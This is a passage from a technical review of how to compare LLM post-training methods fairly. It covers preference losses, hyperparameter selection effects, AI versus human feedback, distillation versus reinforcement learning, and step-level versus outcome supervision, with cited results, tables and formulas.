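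The difference between pairwise and pointwise methods is larger. With the 8B model, the pairwise average was 5.1 points higher on AlpacaEval and 4.9 higher on Arena-Hard. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks, with this model and with Mistral 7B. If the grouping made no difference, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places one time in 70. But the gap was only half a point on AlpacaEval with the 3B model and about a third of a point on summaries, where a pointwise method, APO-Zero, scored highest. In mathematics, the gap was 0.8 points at 7 billion parameters, where the two groups overlapped, and 1.5 at 14 billion, where they did not.

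Averages over four different losses could hide other differences, so the best evidence comes from pairs of methods with the same score function. ORPO and ASFT both use log odds, and ORPO scored 7.4 points higher on AlpacaEval with the 8B model. In mathematics, the team tested two more score functions, each with a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise versions scored 2.4 and 0.9 points higher at 14 billion parameters, but only 0.2 and 0.3 higher at 7 billion. Cal-DPO fits its group less neatly, because its loss contains a DPO-style comparison as well as two pointwise terms.

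Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's capacity. Some prompts get high scores for all their answers and others get low ones. A pointwise loss pushes the model to change these levels, which takes capacity away from ranking the difficult pairs. A pairwise loss does not, because adding a constant to both scores in a pair leaves the loss unchanged. On an easy task the model has enough capacity for both, and on a very hard one it has too little for either, so the difference between the losses should appear at intermediate difficulty.

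The researchers tested this with tiny neural networks that learned to rank pairs of numbers. All the losses ranked equally well when the data contained no differences in level between prompts. When the data did contain such differences, pairwise losses were clearly better for networks with three hidden units, but the results overlapped with one unit and converged above four. The simulation supports the mechanism, but its application to language models is less firmly supported because the researchers inferred each task's difficulty from the model's size and the kind of dataset and did not measure it separately.

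### What tuning tells a method

A bad choice of settings can remove most of DPO's benefit. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They estimate that the best model would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons and the SFT model in 73.3%. The worst models performed worse than the SFT model. They trained only one model per combination, so part of the spread is noise.

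Borrowing settings from another paper is risky too. For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination of settings that did best on one preference dataset was the worst of nine on another. A new method with carefully tuned settings can therefore beat a DPO baseline with borrowed ones even if its loss function is no better.

The untuned baseline has received less information as well as less computation. Scoring a run on a benchmark reveals something about what that benchmark's judge prefers, and choosing the best run passes this information on to the method. A choice among $k$ runs can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits, or about 4.6 bits for 24 runs. That is very little compared with 61,000 preference labels, but it concerns the same questions used to compare the methods.

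In an invented example of this effect, methods A and B are equally good, with an average true win rate of 20% across their possible settings. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. B's developers run one average setting, while A's developers run 20 and report the best score. In the last row, the settings' true win rates also vary, with a standard deviation of two points.

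| Invented case | Average reported score | Average score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| B, one run | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| A, best of 20, all settings equally good | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| A, best of 20, settings differ in quality | 24.2% | 23.3% |

The best of 20 random errors averages 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so luck alone gives A a 1.9-point lead in the second row. In the third row A leads by 4.2 points, of which 3.3 come from finding a better setting and 0.8 from lucky errors (figures are rounded). None of the lead comes from the method. If B also got 20 runs, both scores would be inflated but the expected gap would be zero. Real runs are scored on the same benchmark questions and share some of their errors, so the example's one-point error represents only the part that varies between runs.

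Gorbatovski and colleagues' AlpacaEval scores are also the best in each grid, so they are somewhat inflated. For the 8B model, the grids imply 18 runs each for DPO and IPO, 24 for ORPO, and seven for SimPO, whose learning rate and margin ratio came from earlier work. The pointwise methods had between 24 and 36 runs each. Luck in selection would therefore have favoured the pointwise methods, but they still scored lower.

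Selection affected the order among the four pairwise methods. ORPO's best run scored 28.3%, the highest of all, but its three best runs averaged 25.7%, the lowest of the four. IPO had the highest three-run average, 27.1%. Every pairwise method still scored higher than every pointwise one.

For the 8B model, DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tried, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest. Testing a wider range of learning rates might have raised the scores of either group.

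Developers can tune a method's settings without using the final test. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose settings and checkpoints for DPO and PPO by win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, and kept AlpacaEval for the final scores. Loss on held-out preference pairs is a poor substitute for win rate. Mahadik and colleagues found that choosing by this loss led, on average, to settings about halfway between the best and the worst, and for one model it led to the worst setting for chat.

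### Equal settings and competing claims

Giving every method the same settings does not achieve tuning parity, because $\beta$ plays different roles in different losses. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics, using five training runs per method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. However, SimPO ran with $\beta = 0.1$, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. On a 7-billion-parameter model, also with $\beta = 0.1$, SimPO came first, at 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

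The null result for the other variants is also weaker evidence than it sounds. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, and this difference missed significance only because Li used a strict threshold to correct for 19 comparisons. The experiment could easily have failed to detect an advantage of two or three points.

Developers of new variants continue to report gains. Meng and colleagues agree that tuning is crucial for DPO and every similar method, but maintain that SimPO is significantly better across their set-ups. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports beating the best SimPO results from several rounds of careful tuning. These claims are compatible with either a small real advantage on particular models or the selection effect in the invented example.

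Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusion to fixed pairs with a binary label. Their chat results come from one preference dataset and were judged by models, and they did not test online training, where new answers could change how each loss behaves. The source of the answers may matter more than the loss. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, training DPO on answers from the current model added 23 points on AlpacaEval, about three times the largest gap between any two tuned losses on the 8B model.

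## When the labels come from teachers of different strength

Zephyr, the published model that Hong and colleagues compared with ORPO, imitated conversations written by GPT-3.5 in its SFT phase, then learned with DPO from answers rated by the stronger GPT-4. An improvement in the DPO phase could come from learning by comparison or simply from the switch to a stronger teacher. Several popular open models followed this recipe, and their gains made reinforcement learning from AI feedback look very effective.

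### Letting the stronger model write the answers

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested the two explanations in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call the model that writes the SFT answers the teacher and the model that labels the preference pairs the critic. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with answers from GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts.

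They trained some of the models only to imitate a teacher's answers to all the prompts. They trained the others to imitate answers to 10% of the prompts, and then with DPO on a critic's preferences for the other 90%. Having fewer answers to imitate did the second group little harm, because Llama 7B had hardly improved when trained on more than 10%. The score was the win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval, and the critic was also the judge.

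With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude typically raised the win rate by more than ten points. But imitating the critic's own answers worked at least as well on every base model from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families that was tested. When the critic was also the teacher, its feedback added little or nothing.

On Mistral 7B, DPO with GPT-4's feedback added 14.4 points, while imitating GPT-4's answers added roughly 20. The best of five PPO runs added only 3.4 points, but this is weak evidence about PPO itself because the team had a small computing budget for it and trained only a small set of added weights.

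GPT-4's feedback barely helped Llama 7B, the exception to the ten-point gains. To find out whether Llama 7B's own answers made poor training pairs, Sharma and colleagues swapped the pairs between two models that had both imitated GPT-3.5.

| Model trained with DPO | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

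Changing the pairs made a difference of 2.6 points, compared with 23.5 for changing the base model. The larger figure includes any lead Mistral had before DPO, so it exaggerates how much better Mistral learns from feedback, but poor pairs were still not Llama's main problem.

Each preference pair used to train the feedback models contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, because pairs of two student answers had worked less well. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the feedback models were trained on its answers to every prompt, as the imitating models were, and also on its judgments. They did no better than the imitating models, probably because most of the judgments were predictable, since GPT-4's answer was usually paired with a much weaker one.

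However, the tuning favoured SFT, which got a search over three learning rates, while DPO ran with one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for all models. Better DPO settings might have shown some gain from feedback in the GPT-4 case. But the choice of settings is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same settings produced large gains when GPT-3.5 was the teacher.

### When feedback still helps

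Sharma and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a simulated choice among 100 actions, ranked by their true reward. The teacher's actions centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The other learns a reward model from 500,000 labelled pairs of the student's own actions and moves towards the actions that score higher. Imitation earns more reward, because the student almost never tries a very good action that the labels could reinforce.

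This explains why feedback on a weak model's own answers achieves little, but it fits the language-model experiments less well, because half the answers in those pairs came from the teacher, so good answers were present. Sharma and colleagues' other suggestion, that the base models limit how much DPO can improve them, fits those experiments better.

They found that a significant gain from feedback over imitation requires a strong enough base model and a critic clearly better than the teacher. They also expect feedback to help if the student's samples include answers better than the teacher's and the labels are accurate enough to identify them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can succeed even when the preferred answer is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

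A weak start may also matter less if reinforcement learning continues for long enough. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model wrote eight answers to each of 4,500 health questions, and students imitated either the four best or the four worst. The students that imitated the best answers scored slightly higher at first, but after 300 steps of reinforcement learning the two groups scored about the same. However, because one model wrote all the answers, the best and worst probably differed less than GPT-3.5's answers differ from GPT-4's.

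The result does not directly apply to human feedback. People find it easier to judge answers than to write them, so human demonstrations may be worse than the answers human raters prefer. Language models have less difficulty writing than people do, and comparing two long answers can take them more compute than producing one.

### The same pairs with human and AI labels

In their RLAIF experiments, Lee and colleagues changed the labeller and kept the algorithm. Both sides used the same pairs of answers, the same starting policy, reward models of the same size, and REINFORCE. One reward model learned from the original human labels and the other from labels by PaLM 2 L, Google's large general-purpose model. Human raters then judged the trained policies.

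| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against SFT | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries: the same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against SFT | 64% | 63% |
| Helpful dialogue: the same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model accuracy on human labels: summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model accuracy on human labels: helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
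| Reward model accuracy on human labels: harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, AI and human labels worked equally well within the test's margin of error. On harmlessness, AI labels did significantly better. The reward models trained on AI labels agreed with people less often but still produced policies that people liked as much or more, although Liu and colleagues consider how well the labelling model's preferences match people's a key question about RLAIF.

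Besides coming from different sources, the AI labels were probabilities, while the human labels were plain choices. For summaries, the two reward models also started from different checkpoints, because each was trained from the checkpoint that gave it higher accuracy. The choice of checkpoint changed each model's accuracy by about a point or less.

The AI side also used some human labels. For each task, Lee and colleagues tried up to 11 prompts for the labelling model and kept the one whose labels agreed best with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples. That choice passed on very little information from the human labels.

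The large labelling model's pretraining was also an extra input, much like a larger reward model. To see how much this mattered, the team had a model the same size as the policy label the summaries. This smaller labeller agreed with people 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the team swapped the order of the answers. Yet on this task the win rate fell only from 71% to 68%, and both rates were 59% after adjustment for length.

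Using the small labeller differently had a larger effect. In direct RLAIF, it scored the policy's new answers during training. The resulting policy had a 74% win rate against SFT, and raters preferred its answers to those from ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time. The same labeller judged many more answers in direct RLAIF, so the two versions did not have information parity.

Lee and colleagues estimate that a human label costs \$0.67 and an AI label \$0.06, using 2023 prices for Google's annotation service and GPT-4. At those prices, labeling the 92,000 summary pairs would cost about \$62,000 with people and \$5,500 with a model. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators. Both sides had the same number of pairs, so the experiment compares the two kinds of labels with the inputs held fixed. An equal budget would have bought about 11 times as many AI labels, but the team did not test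 this. They did train on both kinds of labels for the same pairs, and this worked no better than using the human labels alone.

They also didn't train a policy to imitate PaLM 2 L's own summaries. Their results therefore show that a model can replace human labellers, but not that judging is the best use of that model.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Since 2025, much of the work on this question has concerned reasoning. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the student's final answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a method that combines features of both. The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and the training signal for token $t$ is

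$$a_t = \log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Averaged over the student's answers, this is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher at each token. GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (*Reward-Aligned Distillation*, 2026).

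Suppose a student writes eight solutions and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Under GRPO, every token in the correct solutions gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the others gets −0.58, including those in any sound steps. If all eight are wrong, GRPO gives no signal. With a teacher, a token gets −4.1 if the student gives it probability 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, and zero if both give it 0.9.

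A pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit per answer, while a teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalized phrases that led the student to the wrong answer. It barely penalized the answer itself, which was predictable from the preceding text.

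These probabilities contain more than correct solutions. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) used 7,000 mathematics problems that two teachers had both solved and 7,000 that both had failed. One teacher, which had additional reinforcement learning, improved its students slightly more on the problems it had failed than on those it had solved. The other, trained with the same recipe as the student, was ineffective even on problems it had solved. The researchers sorted the problems by a single attempt from each teacher, so the teachers may have been able to solve some of the problems they failed.

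The algebra behind DPO suggests that a teacher trained with reinforcement learning can pass on information about its reward, because the log ratio of its probabilities after training to those before reflects that reward. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used the log ratio from a small model to train other models, including some that already scored higher than the trained small model.

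However, an outcome reward contains information that the teacher's preferences lack, because it depends on what happens when the student itself continues from a step. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a step the teacher favours may lead to a solution that the student cannot finish.

### Matched prompts and starting models

Prominent comparisons of reinforcement learning and distillation usually give distillation an extra input, a strong teacher. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the Qwen3 developers in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, but those hours don't include the teacher's own training. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) calls such a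 comparison "apples-to-oranges" for this reason.

Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fairer test. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps, where reinforcement learning had needed 70. The teacher came from the same weights and rewards, so it added no outside knowledge, and the speed-up came from skipping the search for a good strategy. Training the teacher still requires that search, so this kind of distillation can't replace reinforcement learning unless a suitable teacher already exists.

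Kim and colleagues matched the starting model and the questions too. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 7,500 training questions of the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others.

| Training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.9% | 74.8% |
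| Imitating the trained model's correct answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |

Imitation almost matched reinforcement learning when the answers being imitated came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. When they came from the base model itself, imitation raised the test score by less than a point. The loss was the same in both cases, so the difference in results came from the source of the answers.

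The table also compares two methods with nearly equal information. Self-imitation and reinforcement learning had the same base model, questions and answer checker, yet reinforcement learning scored 11.4 points higher. This may be partly because it used fresh answers throughout and also learned from wrong ones. The two methods did not use equal compute.

With few examples, reinforcement learning can also make better use of an outside teacher's solutions than imitation does. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 128 problems, each with one teacher solution. Imitating the solutions raised the model's average score by 3.0 points. Two reinforcement learning methods showed the model part of a solution, rewarded it for finishing correctly and gradually removed the help. They raised the score by 9.0 and 10.5 points. If the teacher's solutions were correct, they already contained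 the final answers, so the reward added little new information.

A fair comparison of training methods needs the same teacher for each method, because two teachers with similar scores can produce students that perform differently. In *Train4Merge* (2026), a teacher trained with SFT succeeded on 22.79% of tasks on a phone-use benchmark and one trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 23.36%, but their best students reached 19.94% and 24.22%, respectively. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to write shorter solutions. The student scored 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the one that wrote shorter solutions.

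### One teacher, two uses

To separate the effect of feedback from that of a stronger model, the experimenter needs four results. Let $f(t,c)$ be the score when teacher $t$ writes the SFT answers and critic $c$ gives the feedback, with $W$ for the weak model, $S$ for the strong one and $\varnothing$ for no feedback. The usual pipeline reports

$$f(W,S) - f(W,\varnothing).$$

If feedback itself produces the gain, $f(S,S) - f(S,\varnothing)$ should also be large. If the gain comes from the strong model, this difference should be close to zero, and $f(S,\varnothing)$ should be at least as high as $f(W,S)$. Sharma and colleagues found the second pattern, but the difference could also shrink because a better starting model has less room to improve.

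A more direct test compares training on the strong model's answers with training on its judgments. Both versions start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts. In one, the student imitates the strong model's answer to each prompt. In the other, the student writes two answers and the strong model picks the better one. The student must write both answers, because otherwise the training data would contain the strong model's writing as well as its judgments, as Sharma and colleagues' pairs did. A different judge should evaluate the results, since the strong model might favour its own style or the preferences it has just taught.

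Tiwari and Strubell (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, come close to this design. They saved a teacher's answers from its GRPO training, along with their rewards, and used them as either SFT examples or DPO preference pairs. The labels came from the recorded rewards, not from the teacher's judgment. SFT on these answers did worse than ordinary distillation from the finished teacher. DPO performed well but collapsed on weaker students. Starting with SFT on the easiest prompts, then using DPO on prompts with both right and wrong answers, did about as well on average as ordinary distillation. The better way to use a teacher can therefore depend on the student, and a weak student may need answers to imitate before it can learn from comparisons.

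## Feedback of different detail

In most of the comparisons so far, each label recorded only which of two answers was better. Annotators can also rate an answer from one to five, rate it separately for aspects such as correctness and clarity, mark each sentence or reasoning step as right or wrong, or write a critique. Two methods can have the same number of labels on the same answers and still lack information parity, because each of one method's labels contains more information.

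### How many bits a label can carry

A label with $K$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, and it reaches that maximum only if every value is equally likely.

| Feedback | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | 2 | 1 |
| Preference with three strengths in each direction | 6 | 2.6 |
| Five-point rating of one answer | 5 | 2.3 |
| Five-point ratings of five aspects | 3,125 | 11.6 |
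| Right or wrong for each of ten steps | 1,024 | 10 |
| Position of the first wrong step in ten, or none | 11 | 3.5 |
| Critique of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | $10^{500}$ | 1,661 |

The figure for the critique counts every possible string of 100 tokens, and most of the variation among those strings is in wording. A critique that only identifies the first wrong step out of ten and assigns the mistake to one of four categories has 41 possible meanings, or about 5.4 bits. A critique that includes a corrected answer can carry far more information.

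Noise lowers the real figures for every kind of label. If annotators get a share $e$ of preference pairs wrong, each label carries at most

$$1 - H_2(e), \qquad H_2(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e),$$

which is 0.53 bits when 10% of labels are wrong and only 0.19 when 25% are. Disagreement between annotators gives some idea of the noise. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people compare each pair of answers. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the team kept the three most similar judgments on each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. But choosing labels for their agreement is bound to raise agreement, so the raw figure is a better guide to the noise.

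Step labels can be more reliable, depending on the solutions being judged. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), raters agreed 92% of the time on where a solution first went wrong, although the team had already removed the least consistent raters. Solutions with a correct final answer were harder to judge, and agreement on whether all their reasoning was sound was only 0.34 on the same kind of chance-adjusted scale.

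Redundancy lowers the figures too. The information in $n$ labels is

$$H(L_1,\dots,L_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(L_i \mid L_1,\dots,L_{i-1}),$$

so a label that the earlier ones already predict adds almost nothing. In Wang and colleagues' data, the gap between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference between them. The comparisons still added something, because annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

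### Ten thousand pairs or a thousand solutions

Suppose a developer can either collect 10,000 preference pairs or have annotators check 1,000 solutions of ten steps each. Both give up to 10,000 bits if the step labels are independent. This example uses invented times of two minutes to compare two answers and five minutes to check a solution.

| Labels | Maximum bits | Annotator hours | Maximum bits per hour |
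|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 preference pairs | 10,000 | 333 | 30 |
| 1,000 solutions, every step labelled | 10,000 | 83 | 120 |
| 1,000 solutions, first mistake marked | 3,459 | 83 | 42 |
| 1,000 solutions, right or wrong overall | 1,000 | 83 | 12 |

The pairs provide as many total bits as full step labels and far more than first-mistake marks. Both kinds of step feedback provide more bits per hour than the pairs, but first-mistake marks would lose this advantage if checking a solution took more than about seven minutes.

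Noise can also change which kind of feedback carries the most information. If annotators get 25% of the pairs wrong and misplace 8% of the first mistakes at random, the pairs carry at most about 1,900 bits and the first-mistake marks at most about 2,800. None of these figures measures usefulness, since a thousand bits about algebra will not help a model learn when to decline a request.

### Marking steps or checking the final answer

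Process supervision is feedback on each step, and outcome supervision is feedback on the final result. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome supervision, the prompt contained five worked examples, and over several rounds the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and trained on those that reached the correct answer. For process supervision, the model learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. At test time, the team took a majority vote over 96 solutions or used a reward model to choose among them.

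| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Worked solutions barely reduced the number of wrong answers, but they led to sounder reasoning. Each solution contains hundreds of tokens, compared with one to four for a final answer. The training algorithms also differed, with one method using imitation and the other using reinforcement learning.

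The last two rows of the table keep the policy fixed and change only the reward model, but the reward models had very different training data. The outcome model trained on 96 program-checked solutions per problem, about 680,000 in total. This count overstates the information supplied, because the program computed every label from about 7,100 reference answers. The step model trained on 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. The team expanded these marks into 9,856 step labels, but the marks can carry at most about 4,500 bits because each solution has about six steps.

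The step model also started from the weights of the trained outcome model, so it had both kinds of feedback. Its small lead therefore shows what a few step labels add to outcome labels, and even that is uncertain. The rate of faulty reasoning was 0.5% for the step model and 0.6% for the outcome model when both raters had to object to a step, but 6.5% and 8.3% when one objection was enough.

The outcome model had apparently learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the policy against this reward model instead of directly on final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*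 (2026) builds on the same effect. The method rewards a model only for predicting whether a solution is correct. This can also improve the model's step-by-step checking if the steps determine the outcome and the model cannot predict the outcome without examining them.

The next large study favoured step labels much more clearly. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder dataset. A GPT-4-based reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems from 1,860 candidates per problem. On 234 newer exam questions with 100 candidates each, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

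Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the training sets for these two reward models are not comparable. The outcome set was about ten times larger and had no solutions in common with the step set. The team deliberately picked convincing solutions with wrong answers for step labelling, so only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. In the outcome set, solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning also counted as correct.

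### The same solutions with both kinds of label

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained reward model took the place of the human annotators. They sampled between one and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

- Step labels from the large reward model, up to the first step to which it gave more than a 20% chance of being wrong.
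- An overall label from the large reward model, "correct" only if every step passed the same threshold.
- An automatic check of the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Overall labels from the large model came next. They did clearly better than answer checking because the large model could reject a correct answer that came from bad reasoning.

Comparing step labels with the large model's overall labels isolates the effect of detail, because the same model produced both, with the same errors, and the overall label can be computed from the step labels. The overall labels left out only the position of the first mistake. If the comparison had used only answer checking, the measured advantage of step labels would also have reflected their better judgment of which solutions were sound.

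How much the position adds depends on how often solutions are wrong. If a share $q$ of solutions is correct and the first mistake is equally likely at each of $n$ steps, a first-mistake label carries

$$\underbrace{H_2(q)}_{\text{right or wrong}} + \underbrace{(1-q)\log_2 n}_{\text{position of the mistake}}$$

bits. With ten steps, the position adds 0.3 bits to an overall label worth 0.5 when 90% of solutions are correct. When only 10% are correct, the overall label is again worth 0.5 bits, but the position adds 3.0. Lightman and colleagues make the same point in words: on hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more is wrong has little value. However, their large step-trained model also led on the easiest problems, so the number of bits cannot be the whole explanation.

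The experiment measured how well reward models choose among solutions but did not use them to train a policy. The two kinds of reward model also scored solutions differently. The step model multiplied together the probabilities it gave each step of being correct, while the outcome model used a single prediction at the end.

Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first mistake partly to keep the labeling effort similar for process and outcome supervision. If nobody can look up the final answer, an annotator who judges a whole solution must search for a mistake anyway, and marking its position takes little extra work. This argument doesn't apply to MATH, where a program can check the answer with almost no human effort. For the same effort, outcome supervision could therefore use many more solutions. According to Lightman and colleagues, their results suggest that a little process supervision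 and a lot of outcome supervision perform similarly, which would explain why Uesato and colleagues found such a small gap.

### When total scores are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether outcome supervision is harder in principle. In their setting, a policy takes $n$ actions, and action $a_h$ in state $s_h$ earns an unseen reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$. The learner has $N$ recorded sequences and knows only the total reward $R_i$ of each. It can still estimate the reward of every step by finding the function whose sums best match the totals:

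$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{n} r(s_h^i,a_h^i) - R_i\right)^2.$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average according to the estimate. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant,

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\lesssim\; n^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

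The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the recorded data contain that action in that state. Any offline algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the estimated ones, which adds an error of this size.

The theorem has four main conditions. The sequences must be independent samples from one policy, the outcome must be the sum of the step rewards, the true reward function must belong to the set $\mathcal R$, and the data must cover the states and actions that the new policy will reach. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

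The result is surprising because errors at different steps can cancel out, so the totals can be right even when the estimated step rewards are wrong. A new policy might combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel. The proof shows only that the new policy's totals stay nearly right, not that the estimated step rewards are right. It uses states that many recorded sequences pass through. The error built up before such a state must be nearly the same in all of them, and so must the error after it, because otherwise the error in the total would vary too. If the data cover the new policy well, the policy mostly visits such states, so its totals are nearly right.

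A language model's state is normally all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Suppose the new policy chooses each of ten good steps with probability 0.9, and the data contain each with probability 0.3. If the state at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, the coverage coefficient is 3. If the state includes the whole text, the coefficient is $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficient essentially reduces to this larger one when a model's actions are tokens. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about long written solutions.

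Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much more data a learner needs when it has only totals. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, a learner with one total per sequence of $n$ steps needs on the order of $n^4/\varepsilon^2$ sequences, $n$ times as many as with step rewards. With ten steps, it needs ten times as many sequences but about the same number of labels, because each sequence has one label instead of ten.

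This result also assumes that the step rewards add up. A mathematical solution is usually correct only if every step is, so its outcome is closer to a product than a sum. For such outcomes, Ren and Xie prove that a learner's expected shortfall can be at least $\tfrac14(1 - N\,2^{1-n})$ after $N$ solutions of $n$ steps each. Getting the shortfall below one eighth can therefore take 256 solutions when each has 10 steps, and about 262,000 when each has 20.

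For example, if every step offers two choices and only one sequence succeeds, almost all random attempts fail and get the same label. With a label on every step, one attempt would reveal the whole correct sequence. Labels that stop at the first mistake would not help much, because the twentieth step gets a label only if the previous 19 guesses were right. In practice, models choose steps much better than random, so this worst case exaggerates the difficulty.

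A learner that can try new actions is not always better off. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show that outcome feedback is often enough for such a learner too. But they also construct a two-step problem that is easy with step rewards, while with outcome feedback alone the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward.

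Developers can also compute step labels from final answers by sampling many continuations after a step and counting how many reach the right answer. These labels take extra computation but no new human evidence, so a method that uses them has information parity with one trained directly on the final answers. Jia and colleagues prove that the change in expected success caused by a step is a sound reward, but that rewarding the expected success itself can lead to a worse policy.

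### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from comparisons, while a regression reward model learns to predict ratings. Studies had rarely compared them fairly, because most datasets contain only one kind of label. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same answers. Annotators rated each answer from one to five on five aspects, then chose the better of two answers, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why.

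The standard Bradley-Terry loss ignores the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to include it, with $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 3 and $\Delta$ the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one:

$$\text{Margin:}\;\; -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad\qquad \text{Scaled:}\;\; -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

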